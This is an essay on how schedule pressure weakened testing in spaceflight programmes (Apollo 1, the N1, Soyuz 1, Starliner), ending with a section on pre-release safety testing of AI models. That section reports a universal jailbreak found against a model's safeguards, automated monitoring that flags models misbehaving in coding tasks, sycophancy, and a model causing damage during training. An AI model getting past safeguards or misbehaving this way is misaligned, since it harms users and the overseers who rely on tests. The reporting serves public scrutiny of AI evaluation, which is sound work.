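Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo, had been worried about North American since 1965. He took a team to the company's plant in Downey, California, to find out why the spacecraft and the Saturn V's second stage were late. That December he told the company's president, Leland Atwood, in a report that North American's missed deadlines had forced NASA to reschedule the whole program. The reviewers had little confidence that the company would meet its commitments on the spacecraft. They returned in April 1966 and found the company improving.

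The Phillips review shows that NASA knew more than a year before the fire that its contractor, North American, was struggling. The review embarrassed both of them when Congress learned of it in 1967. But it dealt mainly with schedules, costs and management, and the Senate committee that investigated the fire accepted testimony that the review's findings had nothing to do with the accident.

The spacecraft reached Florida in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering orders, or instructions for design changes, still to carry out. Engineers issued 623 more after delivery. North American's first list of unfinished work was incomplete, so NASA did not know how much remained. The board suspected that the company had shipped the spacecraft before properly finishing its design and testing. It also noted that nobody had run a vibration test on a complete spacecraft in flight condition. Such a test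 could have shown whether shaking damaged the wiring or pipes.

Much of the later work took place inside the cabin. Workers removed the unit that controlled the cabin air more than once because of design changes and coolant leaks. The coolant could corrode wires, and its dried residue could burn and conduct electricity. There were six recorded leaks or spills, totaling 90 ounces (about 2.7 liters). The board found no evidence that coolant started the fire, but repeated work in a small space full of exposed wires gave people many chances to damage something.

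Thomas Baron, a quality inspector at North American, complained in December 1966 about poor workmanship, dirty conditions and unauthorized departures from test procedures. His superiors found that many of his complaints were true but that none was serious enough to cause a disaster. The company fired him in early January. Baron had a reputation for reporting everything, and much of his evidence was hearsay. He was right that the work was often careless, but he did not identify pure oxygen on the pad as the danger.

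Test teams worked around the clock through the fall, and NASA revised the timetable in November and again in December. According to NASA, testing was five days ahead of schedule on 20 January, and the teams had no work planned for Sunday the 22nd. They were therefore not racing to make up a delay when the plugs-out test began, although NASA had already relaxed the timetable they were ahead of.

They still left little time between tests. The plugs-in test, a similar rehearsal with the ground connections in place, ended at 3:00 a.m. on 26 January. The plugs-out test started less than 29 hours later, before engineers had finished reviewing the data. The rules required the test conductor to sign a list showing that all essential work was complete. The list dated from 23 January and there had been no time to update it, so he recorded that it was unsigned and went ahead. Engineers had discussed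 the open items and thought none of them should stop the test.

### The 209 revised pages

NASA replaced 209 of the procedure's 275 pages the evening before the test. This is the most quoted sign of haste, but the page count overstates the revision, because workers had to reprint both sides of a sheet if one side changed. The panel on test procedures found that fewer than 25 percent of the line items had changed. Only about 1 percent of the changes corrected technical errors in the original.

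Many of the changes were reasonable. Some matched the procedure to the astronauts' checklist or to the launch countdown, which had first appeared on 23 January. Others applied lessons from the plugs-in test. Engineers had seen preliminary copies two days before the test, but the final version came out at 5:30 p.m. on 26 January, about 14.5 hours before the test began. Some people worried about this at a meeting that evening, but the team decided to continue. Another four pages arrived at 10:00 a.m. the next day, two hours into the test.

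The panel concluded that the late revision had kept people from becoming familiar with the procedure but was not known to have contributed to the fire. That seems fair. A calmer week might have made the search for the radio fault more orderly, but even with an earlier version of the procedure, the test would have had the same closed hatch, oxygen and flammable nylon.

A complaint from the head of the space center's safety office is better evidence that hurry weakened safety. In February 1967 he wrote that Apollo's engineers often submitted hazardous procedures far too late. His staff sometimes had as little as two days to review them, and engineers sometimes published changes on the day of a test. The plugs-out procedure never went to his office, so these delays did not directly cause the fire. But an office with two days to check tests already marked as hazardous would have had little time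 to look for danger in other tests.

### The case for habit

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) instead concludes that a long run of successful tests and flights with pure oxygen had made NASA overconfident and complacent. The committee found no adequate reason for the failure to recognize the danger. NASA officials told it they thought they had eliminated every source of ignition.

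Kurt Debus, who ran the Kennedy Space Center, said much the same. He told Congress that NASA had known about the fire risk since Alan Shepard's first flight in 1961, but that a tradition had grown up in which nobody understood how violent or fast a fire would be. Borman, who had spent two weeks in pure oxygen on Gemini 7, said he had not considered the plugs-out test hazardous at all and would have climbed into the spacecraft that day without hesitation.

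The spacecraft's earlier tests were only weak evidence that it was safe. Borman said it had spent 62.2 hours full of pure oxygen, including about six hours at 16.5 psi. That was longer than it spent at high pressure on the pad before the fire. But if fires had broken out at random in such conditions once every two hours on average, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of six hours passing without one.

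The flights before Apollo added many more hours, but in different spacecraft. Apollo's cabin was larger and more complicated, and its hatch opened inward, while the hatches on Mercury and Gemini opened outward. Fires also spread more slowly at the low pressure used in orbit, and a crew there could vent the oxygen into space. Success in orbit was therefore weak evidence that a test on the pad would be safe from fire.

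NASA had warnings about the fire risk. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, surveyed the literature for the agency and warned that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in pure oxygen. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, wrote that the danger of fire was especially great on the launch pad. American Spacecraft also lists oxygen fires at an Air Force base, a Navy diving unit and a company in California between 1964 and 1966.

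Borman's team had studied fire before Gemini 7, but mainly in flight. Borman believed a fire in orbit was more serious than one on the ground, where help was near. Congressman Joseph Karth replied that this was true "unless you are locked in."

### North American's reply

North American did not accept that bad workmanship had necessarily caused the fire. John McCarthy, who directed research, engineering and testing for the company's space division, suggested that Grissom might have scraped the insulation off a wire while moving around the cabin. Congressional investigators strongly rejected the idea, and Borman, the first astronaut to enter the burned spacecraft, said he had seen no evidence that anyone had kicked a wire.

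Nobody can rule out McCarthy's theory completely, because the fire destroyed much of the evidence and the recordings show that the crew moved in the half minute before they reported the fire. But the theory explains only the spark. Astronauts have to move around a spacecraft, and if an ordinary movement could start a fire that killed everyone within half a minute, the design was unsafe whoever damaged the wire.

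The company also had reason to feel shut out. George Jeffs, its chief Apollo engineer, attended several of the Review Board's meetings and believed he was a member, until a board representative told him that he was not and gave no reason. North American employees did serve on several panels that gathered evidence for the board.

In public the company put more effort into reform than into defending itself. Atwood told the Senate that it had substantially changed its management. It hired William Bergen, a former president of its rival Martin Marietta, to run its space division. These changes were sensible after the Phillips review, but they did not settle who should have recognized the danger, a responsibility NASA shared.

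### Hurry or habit

Habit is the best explanation for why the fire was so deadly. NASA had used pure oxygen since its first crewed flights, judged materials by how they burned at low pressure, and classified the plugs-out test as safe before this spacecraft reached the pad. The decision to seal the crew in pure oxygen came three months before the test. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to question these choices, and Borman's testimony suggests that hardly anyone saw a need to.

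Hurry better explains the poor wiring, unfinished work and weak paperwork. It probably made a spark more likely, because the factory shipped an incomplete spacecraft that many workers then had to change at the launch site. A tired team with another test to prepare may also have been less likely to check whether its assumptions still held, though the investigators found no specific moment when someone spotted the fire risk and ignored it to save time.

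Borman said he had never seen anyone at NASA sacrifice a crew's safety for money or schedule. As an astronaut, he had more reason than most to care about crew safety, but he was also defending the agency he worked for. Even if he was right, people may have hurried past a danger without noticing it. The board reached a similar conclusion, that Apollo's engineers had concentrated so much on the hard problems of space travel that they neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety."

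### What NASA changed

The Review Board wanted NASA to limit and control flammable materials, shorten the time needed to escape, and show through full-scale fire tests that the rebuilt cabin was safe. It did not demand that NASA stop using pure oxygen. Adding nitrogen or helium would reduce the risk of fire but require equipment to measure and control the mixture, and a fault in that equipment could leave a crew without enough oxygen.

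NASA kept pure oxygen at low pressure in orbit but stopped filling the cabin with it on the launch pad. Later crews had a cabin mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen on the pad, while breathing pure oxygen inside their suits. At 16.7 psi, that mixture contains about 10 psi of oxygen, still three times as much as ordinary air. NASA therefore also had to replace much of the nylon and other flammable material, partly with glass-fiber cloth.

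A single hatch that opened outward replaced the two inner ones. North American had been designing a new hatch before the fire because astronauts wanted an easier way out for spacewalks and at the end of a flight. After the fire, speed became the main requirement. Borman told Congress that designers hoped to cut the opening time to two or three seconds, and that the crew would have survived with such a hatch. He also worried about making a hatch so easy to open that someone could open it by accident in space.

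For test procedures, the board recommended that managers continually check the safety of every test and that emergency teams train regularly. It also wanted NASA to delay any test if its procedures or major changes had not reached people in good time. Under such a rule, the revision on the evening of 26 January could have postponed the plugs-out test.

At every site the panel examined, safety staff could already stop a test in progress, either directly or through the test conductor. Astronauts could also refuse to enter a spacecraft they considered unsafe. Nobody used these powers on 27 January because nobody thought the test was dangerous. Expanding them would therefore have achieved little unless NASA also changed who reviewed its tests and what they looked for. In January 1968 the Senate committee reported that NASA had made many changes in design, operations, management and procedures.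 Congress had also created an independent panel to advise the agency on safety.

The rocket under Apollo 1 was undamaged, and NASA used it to launch the first lunar module, without a crew, in January 1968. The next crewed flight, Apollo 7, launched on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. That left less than 15 months to meet Kennedy's deadline, so the recovery is also evidence of how much harm the deadline did. Apollo 7's crew, Walter Schirra, Donn Eisele and Walter Cunningham, had been the backups for Apollo 1. Four weeks before the fire, they had tested the Apollo 1 spacecraft in an altitude chamber and said they were satisfied with it.

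## Was the race to blame, or money and management?

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for 20 months and still met its deadline. Soviet engineers never fired the N1's first stage on the ground, even after they had lost the race. Both facts count against the idea that racing alone makes programs skip tests. Participants and historians have also blamed a shortage of money, rivalry between Soviet designers, and managers who used scarce equipment in the wrong order.

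### Dates that left no room for a test

Kennedy gave Apollo about eight and a half years. The Soviet decree of August 1964 allowed three to four and a half years for a landing, and a test stand for the N1's first stage would have taken three to four years to build. NASA first fired a complete Saturn V first stage in April 1965, almost four years after Kennedy set the goal. At that pace, a program starting in August 1964 would have first fired one in mid-1968. The comparison is a little unfair, because Soviet designers had been working on the N1 since 1960, but it shows how tight their schedule was.

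The race helped set those dates. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, NASA's May 1964 launch of a Saturn I with a model Apollo spacecraft alarmed Soviet managers most. Two months later Korolev persuaded Khrushchev to commit to a landing.

Designers then had to work out of order. Soviet engineers normally finished a draft plan before making the working drawings that factories built from. In NASA's edition of his memoirs, Chertok writes that the lunar spacecraft's working drawings were due between April and June 1965, but its draft plan was not due until August. The schedule set aside 1966 both for developing the engines, stages and spacecraft and for starting to fly them. Officials at the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons and space projects, knew many of the dates were "phony" and did not approve the schedule in 1965 or 1966.

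Some of the pressure was domestic. In *Challenge to Apollo*, published by NASA, the historian Asif Siddiqi explains that Soviet enterprises had to present the Communist Party with a "gift" on major anniversaries. The 50th anniversary of the Revolution, in November 1967, mattered far more to them than the end of the decade. That deadline would have existed even without Apollo, but Soviet leaders might not then have chosen a Moon flight as the gift.

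Korolev did not always put beating the Americans first either. In September 1965 he had to choose a guidance system for a spacecraft that would carry two people around the Moon without landing. His own staff offered a lighter one and warned that Nikolay Pilyugin's would delay the project by two or three years. Korolev still chose Pilyugin's, because rejecting it would have broken an unspoken agreement between the two men, who had worked together for 20 years.

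### Too little money, too many projects

In December 1966 Ustinov, the party's secretary for the defense industry, asked Mozzhorin's research institute for an honest report on why the lunar program was behind. Mozzhorin brought posters comparing the money a landing would need each year with what the state could afford. He said a landing in 1968 was impossible. He expected flight tests to begin only at the end of 1969 or, more likely, in 1970, even if the program received full funding from the start of 1967.

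Mozzhorin also wanted to spend much more on ground testing. He argued that this would make the whole program cheaper, because engineers could not keep launching rockets as large as the N1 until one worked. Keldysh suggested taking money from spy satellites and scientific probes. Mozzhorin had expected this, and his posters showed that the budgets of all the space programs together came to only a fifth of the extra money the N1 needed.

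The N1 first flew in February 1969, earlier than Mozzhorin had thought possible, but without a test firing of its first stage or a finished electrical test rig. His estimate may have been fair for a program that did those tests.

The armed forces had little interest in helping. They were trying to match the American nuclear arsenal, and the organizations that built missiles also built spacecraft. Korolev's own bureau was developing a solid-fuel missile alongside the N1. In January 1965 the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told Air Force officials that the country could not afford flights to the Moon. His successor, Andrei Grechko, refused a request for people and money and said he opposed such flights altogether.

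The money that reached the lunar program was split among rival projects. In 1965 Korolev asked the leadership to end work on Vladimir Chelomey's UR-500 rocket and concentrate on the N1. This would have saved resources, but also protected Korolev's control of crewed spaceflight. Instead, a decree that October kept the flight around the Moon separate from the landing, with its own spacecraft and Chelomey's rocket. Factories were to build 15 complete sets of that hardware in two years. In 1967 Chelomey won approval for another Moon rocket, which the government dropped a year later.

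Rivalry affected engine testing more directly. Siddiqi (2014) reports in *Fighting Each Other* that Valentin Glushko's missile engines took up most of the country's best rocket-engine test site. Kuznetsov struggled to get access for the N1's engines, and his own test facilities were meager and late.

Lack of money is a less convincing reason for the missing first-stage test stand. Voskresenskiy estimated that the stand would cost a hundred million rubles, about 2 percent of the 4.5 billion that the journalist Sergei Leskov later gave as the cost of the whole lunar project. The estimate was rough and the real cost might have been several times higher, but a program that built parts for more than half a dozen giant rockets could probably have afforded the stand over ten years. But Korolev lacked money and builders in 1965, when work would have had to start.

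### How the quarrel became the story

Soviet citizens first read about the N1 in August 1989, when the government newspaper *Izvestiia* published Leskov's essay on the failed Moon program. Censors had rejected the essay repeatedly, and it appeared only after a senior minister personally approved it. More articles and interviews followed. Siddiqi writes that the people telling the story kept returning to a quarrel between Korolev and Glushko that they believed had doomed the rocket from the start.

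Korolev and Glushko quarrelled over propellants. Glushko wanted nitrogen tetroxide and UDMH, a toxic fuel. These propellants can stay in a rocket's tanks for long periods and ignite on contact with each other. Korolev wanted liquid oxygen and kerosene, which give more lift for the same weight. In July 1962 a commission led by Keldysh sided with Korolev, and Glushko refused to build the engines. Khrushchev tried to reconcile the two men by inviting them and their wives to his country house, but failed. The job went to Kuznetsov, who had never flown a rocket engine.

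Siddiqi accepts that the quarrel did great harm but asks why the Soviet system could not settle it. Design bureaus depended on large contracts and competed hard for them. Officials knew too little about space projects to judge between proposals and feared offending a designer's powerful friends, so they often funded several projects for the same purpose. Glushko could safely refuse to work on the N1 because the military needed his missile engines. Two other designers in the same positions might have quarreled too.

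There are other reasons to be careful with the personal version. Korolev had died in 1966 and Glushko in January 1989, so neither could answer it. Two of the main witnesses, Chertok and Vasiliy Mishin, came from Korolev's bureau and had a stake in who was blamed. The letters that Siddiqi cites show that the dispute was real and bitter. But when Glushko took over the bureau in 1974, he proposed a new family of giant rockets that burned liquid oxygen and kerosene, the combination he had refused to use for the N1.

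The quarrel helps explain why an inexperienced bureau built the engines and had trouble testing them, but not why Korolev turned down the test stand for the first stage more than two years later. Glushko's engines were about as powerful as Kuznetsov's, so the first stage would still have needed two dozen or more, and engineers would still have had to find out how they behaved together.

### Flight hardware first

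Chertok complained that factories equipped the flight rockets before the test rigs. Pilyugin's account of his workload in 1965, which Chertok also records, suggests why. Pilyugin had to supply the N1's control instruments at almost the same time for a test rig, separate tests of the instruments, a trial rocket and the first flight rocket. That came to more than 2,000 new instruments in a year. His factory could not make that many, and other factories would not take the work because the drawings were still unproven.

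Pilyugin did not intend to be the first to complain, because he expected the engines to be later than his instruments and somebody else to get the blame. If every chief designer reasoned this way, nobody would report the real delay. Test rigs were probably an easy place to save, because managers can launch a rocket before its test rig is complete, but not without its instruments.

The meeting in December 1966 went much the same way. Ustinov was furious at Mozzhorin's report. He asked for the opinion of Sergey Okhapkin, who was standing in for Mishin, and Okhapkin promised to meet the party's deadlines if he got help. Vladimir Barmin, who was building the launch site, agreed with Mozzhorin but kept quiet because nobody asked him. Ustinov then told the minister in charge to look into Mozzhorin's "unhealthy attitude". Chertok believed that Ustinov and Keldysh fully understood the situation and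 were exaggerating their anger.

Bad management is a strong explanation because giving the first set of instruments to the test rig would have cost little extra money. But it would have delayed the launch, and nobody dared to propose that. The launch dates therefore partly determined the order in which factories delivered equipment. Chertok was also one of the managers he criticizes, and his team supplied equipment for the same rockets.

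### What the comparisons show

Apollo had a rival and a public deadline, yet its engineers fired the Saturn V's stages on the ground, so a deadline alone cannot explain why the Soviets did not do the same with the N1. But Apollo also had more money, an earlier start and engines that could run more than once, and we cannot tell from the comparison which of these kept the ground firings in the program. The comparison also does not show that the deadline was harmless. NASA gave up most of its planned uncrewed flights partly to save time, and it might have cut ground tests too if it had started three years later.

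The N1's third rocket flew 23 months after Apollo 11 landed and its fourth 40 months after, both still without a ground firing of the first stage. If the race had been the only obstacle, managers could have used the years after July 1969 to build a test stand. Chertok and a colleague proposed doing so, but nobody built it.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the original decision. A stand ordered on the day of the Moon landing would have been ready between July 1972 and July 1973, too late for the third launch and barely in time for the fourth. The race could therefore have caused the omission of a stand in 1964, even though none was added after the race ended. Losing the race also made the N1 harder to defend against its critics, so managers may have felt they needed a successful launch even more. They did order reusable engines that could be fired before flight, which improved testing.

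Apollo's pause after the fire shows that a program can stop crewed flights for 20 months in the middle of a race and still finish on time. NASA continued uncrewed flights during those months, launching the first two Saturn Vs and testing a lunar module in space. The Saturn V had also been running late before the fire, so the pause delayed Apollo by much less than 20 months. NASA paused after three deaths, so the pause doesn't show whether it would have stopped for a warning.

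### Soyuz 1

On 23 April 1967, less than three months after the Apollo fire, Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft. Both of its parachutes failed on the return, and he died in the crash. The accident delayed the Soviet lunar program by 18 months, nearly as long as the gap in Apollo's crewed flights.

*Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*, a NASA study by Barth, Lilley and colleagues (2020), describes the problems that preceded Komarov's launch. Engineers expected to check the first flight model in 30 days, but the work took four months and they found 2,123 defects. Parachutes failed in two of seven drops from an aircraft. Attempts to fly the spacecraft without a crew in November 1966, December 1966 and February 1967 all failed. Shortly before Komarov's flight, military inspectors counted about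 100 unresolved problems.

At the review on 14 April, a military officer named Kirillov listed hundreds of issues from the tests and called the spacecraft "undercooked". Mishin lost his temper and said he would teach Kirillov how to work. The commission approved the spacecraft for fueling.

The accounts that Barth and colleagues quote all describe political pressure, but they link it to different dates. Siddiqi points to May Day, eight days after the launch, while a Russian source names a summit of communist parties in Karlovy Vary. The study's own summary mentions the 50th anniversary of the Revolution, which was more than six months away. All three were communist occasions, but race pressure probably made it harder to delay the flight past such a date, since no Soviet crew had flown for more than two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. Participants denied that the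 leaders had directly ordered them to hurry. Siddiqi thinks the unspoken pressure was stronger, partly because leading designers feared for their jobs.

The parachute failure is a good example of what can happen when tests use the wrong hardware. The main parachute stuck in its container. The small parachute that should have pulled it out stayed attached and kept the reserve from filling with air. In Chertok's theory, workers had baked the capsule's heat protection with the parachute container already installed but without its proper cover, and a glue-like material got inside. The capsules in the drop tests had ordinary foam and were never baked. In the first uncrewed capsules, the containers had arrived late, so workers installed them after the baking. Barth and colleagues present the damage as fact in their summary, although the source in their appendix calls it an unofficial explanation.

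If Chertok was right, fixing all the known defects might not have saved Komarov. Another uncrewed flight with a capsule made the same way probably would have saved him, because the parachute would have failed with nobody on board. Soyuz 2 was available and suitable for that flight. It was due to launch with its own crew the next day and meet Komarov in orbit, and inspectors later found the same problem in its parachute container.

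### Starliner's tests in segments

Engineers on Boeing's Starliner missed a fault in this way under much less obvious pressure. NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX flew its capsule there without a crew in March 2019, and Boeing tried the same on 20 December that year. Starliner's clock was about 11 hours wrong because its software had read the time from the rocket too early. The capsule missed an engine burn and used so much fuel correcting its position that it could not reach the station.

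During the flight, engineers checked the rest of the software and found another error. It could have made the discarded service module, which carried the main engines, bump into the capsule before re-entry. They corrected it a few hours before landing.

In February 2020 John Mulholland, who managed the program at Boeing, said that engineers had tested the mission software in segments. Their joint test with the rocket's builder ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. A continuous run from launch to docking would have taken more than a day. If the joint test had continued as far as the missed burn, it would have exposed the clock error. Mulholland said that his team had thought shorter tests made more sense and had not been trying to save money.

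Boeing had reasons to hurry, since both companies were years late and SpaceX was ahead. But Mulholland's account contains no evidence that this affected the choice of tests, and he had an obvious interest in denying it. The full test was clearly short and cheap compared with the repeat flight, for which Boeing set aside $410 million. The engineers skipped it because testing in segments seemed to check the same things.

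### Eight accidents and their causes

Individual cases make it easy to pick the explanation one prefers. Barth and colleagues tried to be more systematic by examining eight accidents and near-accidents from the early days of spaceflight programs, including Apollo 1, Soyuz 1 and the first Space Shuttle mission. They sorted the causes in the investigators' reports into 66 types, counting a cause if there was enough evidence that it had contributed, and found 180 in all. The table lists the nine most frequent types, excluding causes specific to the people, equipment and information at the scene.

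| Type of cause | Times found | Accidents, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Weak technical controls or risk management | 16 | 8 |
| Incomplete procedures | 12 | 7 |
| Design and development problems | 10 | 6 |
| Inadequate inspection requirements | 9 | 6 |
| Failure to learn from earlier incidents | 7 | 6 |
| Inadequate schedule controls | 6 | 5 |
| Poor planning of tasks | 5 | 5 |
| Poorly designed organization | 5 | 5 |
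| Weak safety culture | 5 | 5 |

Schedule problems contributed to five of the eight accidents, always alongside other causes. Five of the six recorded schedule problems involved dates that were too optimistic. The causes most often linked to schedule problems, such as a weak safety culture or pressure from senior officials, each appeared in only two of the six cases, so they did not contribute to accidents in one typical way.

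"Inadequate schedule controls" also covers much more than race pressure. For SpaceShipTwo, a private spaceplane that broke up in 2014, it meant regulators had only 120 days to review an application for a test permit. For Apollo 1, it meant North American had shipped a spacecraft with too much unfinished work. The entry for Soyuz 1 is based on a single sentence from Siddiqi, that the pace at the launch site "was intense". The researchers listed political pressure to launch as a separate cause.

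One of the Shuttle cases closely resembles Apollo 1, though NASA had no Moon race to win. On 19 March 1981, crews rehearsed the countdown for the first Shuttle launch while other workers filled the rear of the spacecraft with nitrogen to look for leaks. Managers had authorized more than 500 departures from standard procedures to fit in work like this. The main schedule did not mark the nitrogen test as hazardous, so safety staff hardly reviewed it. When the control room announced that the area was clear, technicians went inside, and three died from lack of oxygen. Investigators found that engineers were still sending procedures to the safety office too late, a problem Congress had heard about after the Apollo fire.

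The study's main weakness is that it includes only failures. Overoptimistic schedules are common in spaceflight, so finding them in five out of eight cases does not show that they make accidents more likely without a similar count for successful programs. The researchers could use only events with formal investigation reports, and some of those reports did not cover management at all. They usually could not question the investigators, and they had to use judgment to sort the causes, although the whole team reviewed the results.

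As a check, a researcher outside the team sorted 513 recommendations that NASA's safety advisory panel had made over 40 years. Schedule control was again among the most common subjects. That suggests the category was not just a product of eight unusual cases, but the recommendations show what worried the panel rather than what caused accidents.

### When schedule pressure weakens testing

Schedule pressure did the most harm to testing when four conditions held at once. The test would finish too late to meet the promised date, there was no money to run it alongside other work, in practice nobody could stop the launch, and a substitute for the test looked good enough. The table applies these conditions to four cases, and several of its entries are judgments.

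| Condition | N1 first stage | Soyuz 1 | Starliner, 2019 | Saturn V stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test too late for the date | Yes; stand ready in 1968, first flight due in 1966 | Yes; another uncrewed flight would probably have missed May Day | Doubtful; the full run took about a day | No; firings began in 1965, flights in 1967 |
| No money to run it in parallel | Yes, in 1964–65 | Probably not; Soyuz 2 was ready | No, according to Boeing | No |
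| Nobody able to stop the launch | Yes, in practice | Yes, in practice | No | No |
| Substitute that looked good enough | Flights, upper-stage firings and KORD | Drop tests with different capsules | Tests in segments | Not needed; NASA kept the firings |

A late test is much less of a problem if a program has the resources to run it alongside other work. NASA fired test copies of the Saturn V's stages while factories built the flight stages, so a firing did not have to delay the rest of the program. Korolev had too few builders for the launch pads, let alone a test stand, so every month spent on the stand could have delayed the launch.

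Formal authority was a poor guide to who could stop a launch. General Kurushin objected to the first N1 launch, and the minister responded by lobbying Kurushin's superior. Kirillov could report the faults in Soyuz 1 but could not make Mishin act on them. By contrast, NASA's managers had crews take the first Saturn V apart in May 1967 to look for cracked welds. But this was four months after the Apollo 1 fire, and the managers might have been less cautious before it.

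Having a substitute for the full test is the only condition that clearly applies to all three failures in the table. Apollo 1 was similar, because years of safe flights with pure oxygen took the place of a full-scale fire test. A plausible substitute lets people skip a test without feeling reckless and gives them an answer to anyone who objects. Starliner suggests that people can skip the full test even when it would fit the schedule and the budget. In such cases, more time or money would help only if somebody first asked which faults the substitute could not reveal.

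## How much testing AI models get before release

AI companies replace their models much faster than anyone can build rockets. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 in 69 days. At that pace, a company that tested every model for six months, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4, would have two newer models ready before it released the first.

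Critics say companies keep up this pace by testing less. The companies reply that they test faster, start earlier and release in stages. Both can be right, because the number of days of testing before a release is a poor measure of what the tests could find.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text, then adjusts its behavior by showing it good answers and rewarding responses that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that followed in spring 2025. Engineers ran the candidate model through "offline" evaluations, which are fixed sets of problems in areas such as math, coding and personality. Experienced staff spent hours talking with it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly covered deliberate misuse and sensitive subjects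 such as suicide. Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

The most capable models go through two more kinds of test. Evaluators test whether the model could help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. "Red teams" inside and outside the company try to get around its safeguards.

Many of the safety scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from testing the model alone, without safeguards such as filters. This is a good way to learn how the model behaves if a filter fails, but someone also has to test the model and its safeguards together.

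Companies also let some outsiders test their models, including the independent organizations METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that companies don't have to follow these testers' advice. Each company decides for itself whether to release a model, and describes its tests in a system card. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model, so most outside experts could not examine the evidence until the public already had it.

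### The critics' case

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its new models. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had a few days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that testing had fewer resources and that OpenAI spent less time reducing risks.

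City AM attributes the shorter testing time to competition from Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly attributes it to competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Race pressure is a plausible explanation, but the testers may not have known why they lost time. Their accounts are better evidence of how long they had, and because eight people made the same complaint, it is hard to dismiss as the view of one unhappy employee.

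The newspaper also reported that testers often worked on earlier checkpoints instead of the final model, according to a short summary, *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*. If an early checkpoint can help someone make a weapon, the finished model probably can too, so the warning is still useful. A reassuring result is less reliable, because later training may add abilities or weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

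Fifteen months later, in July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints. Some testers said they had days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers, and the company capped their requests, so they reached the limit before finishing a large evaluation.

Good tests have also become expensive. Many models now score so highly on the usual hacking tests that the results hardly distinguish them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer had asked for a harder version of one test, in which models would find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to buy information about those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with ten could cost up to a million dollars. One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the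 open internet instead, which would have turned the test into an attack on real systems.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to the fact that companies let outsiders in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. For example, METR evaluated GPT-5 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR stated this at the top of the report and added that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

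Testing of GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026 exposed a different gap. OpenAI's public version of the model relied on safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside red teams had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer, the institute could not verify the final configuration itself.

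Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe. He did not claim that it was dangerous. The case also complicates the argument about time, since six hours were enough to find a serious fault. The institute did not get a second look at the system after OpenAI had changed it.

### The developers' case

Developers can reply that computers now do much of the work that once took testers months. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used an automated attacker to generate prompts that might trick the model into giving harmful help. Half of the prompts in each evaluation came from an attacker that the company had not used in training, to check that the model had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks. In another evaluation, engineers replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's internal use to see how often the model misbehaved. A person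 who spent ten minutes reviewing each task would need about 9,000 hours, or more than four working years. The model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Automation makes tests faster, but people still have to set them up correctly and interpret the results. Nineteen days after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI corrected its published scores on a set of health questions because it had run the evaluation with the wrong settings. It had also added a warning to the card's section on alignment, which covers whether the model does what people intend. The company wrote that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other situations.

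Another defense is that developers now start testing models before training ends. OpenAI let its staff use GPT-6 Astra only after the model had passed a set of alignment evaluations, and restricted that use at first. Automated monitoring could alert people who had the power to stop the model's work. When OpenAI introduced these rules, it paused any work that did not comply.

Some critics want testing to start earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that release to the public is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model can cause damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as one did in July 2026. On this view, counting the days before release misses the most important tests. But outsiders usually see far less of a model's training than of the nearly finished model, so the argument for early testing also supports giving them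 earlier access.

Developers also release models in stages. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra widely but give a group of testers first access to its most advanced hacking abilities. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI published a system card before general release and promised an updated one later. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organizations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

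In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer the first Claude Mythos for general use. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, writes in *Claude Mythos* that the model could have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all major software. The decision is good evidence that a company may act on an alarming result even when doing so costs sales, but weaker evidence that it would act on a borderline result, which is easier to explain away.

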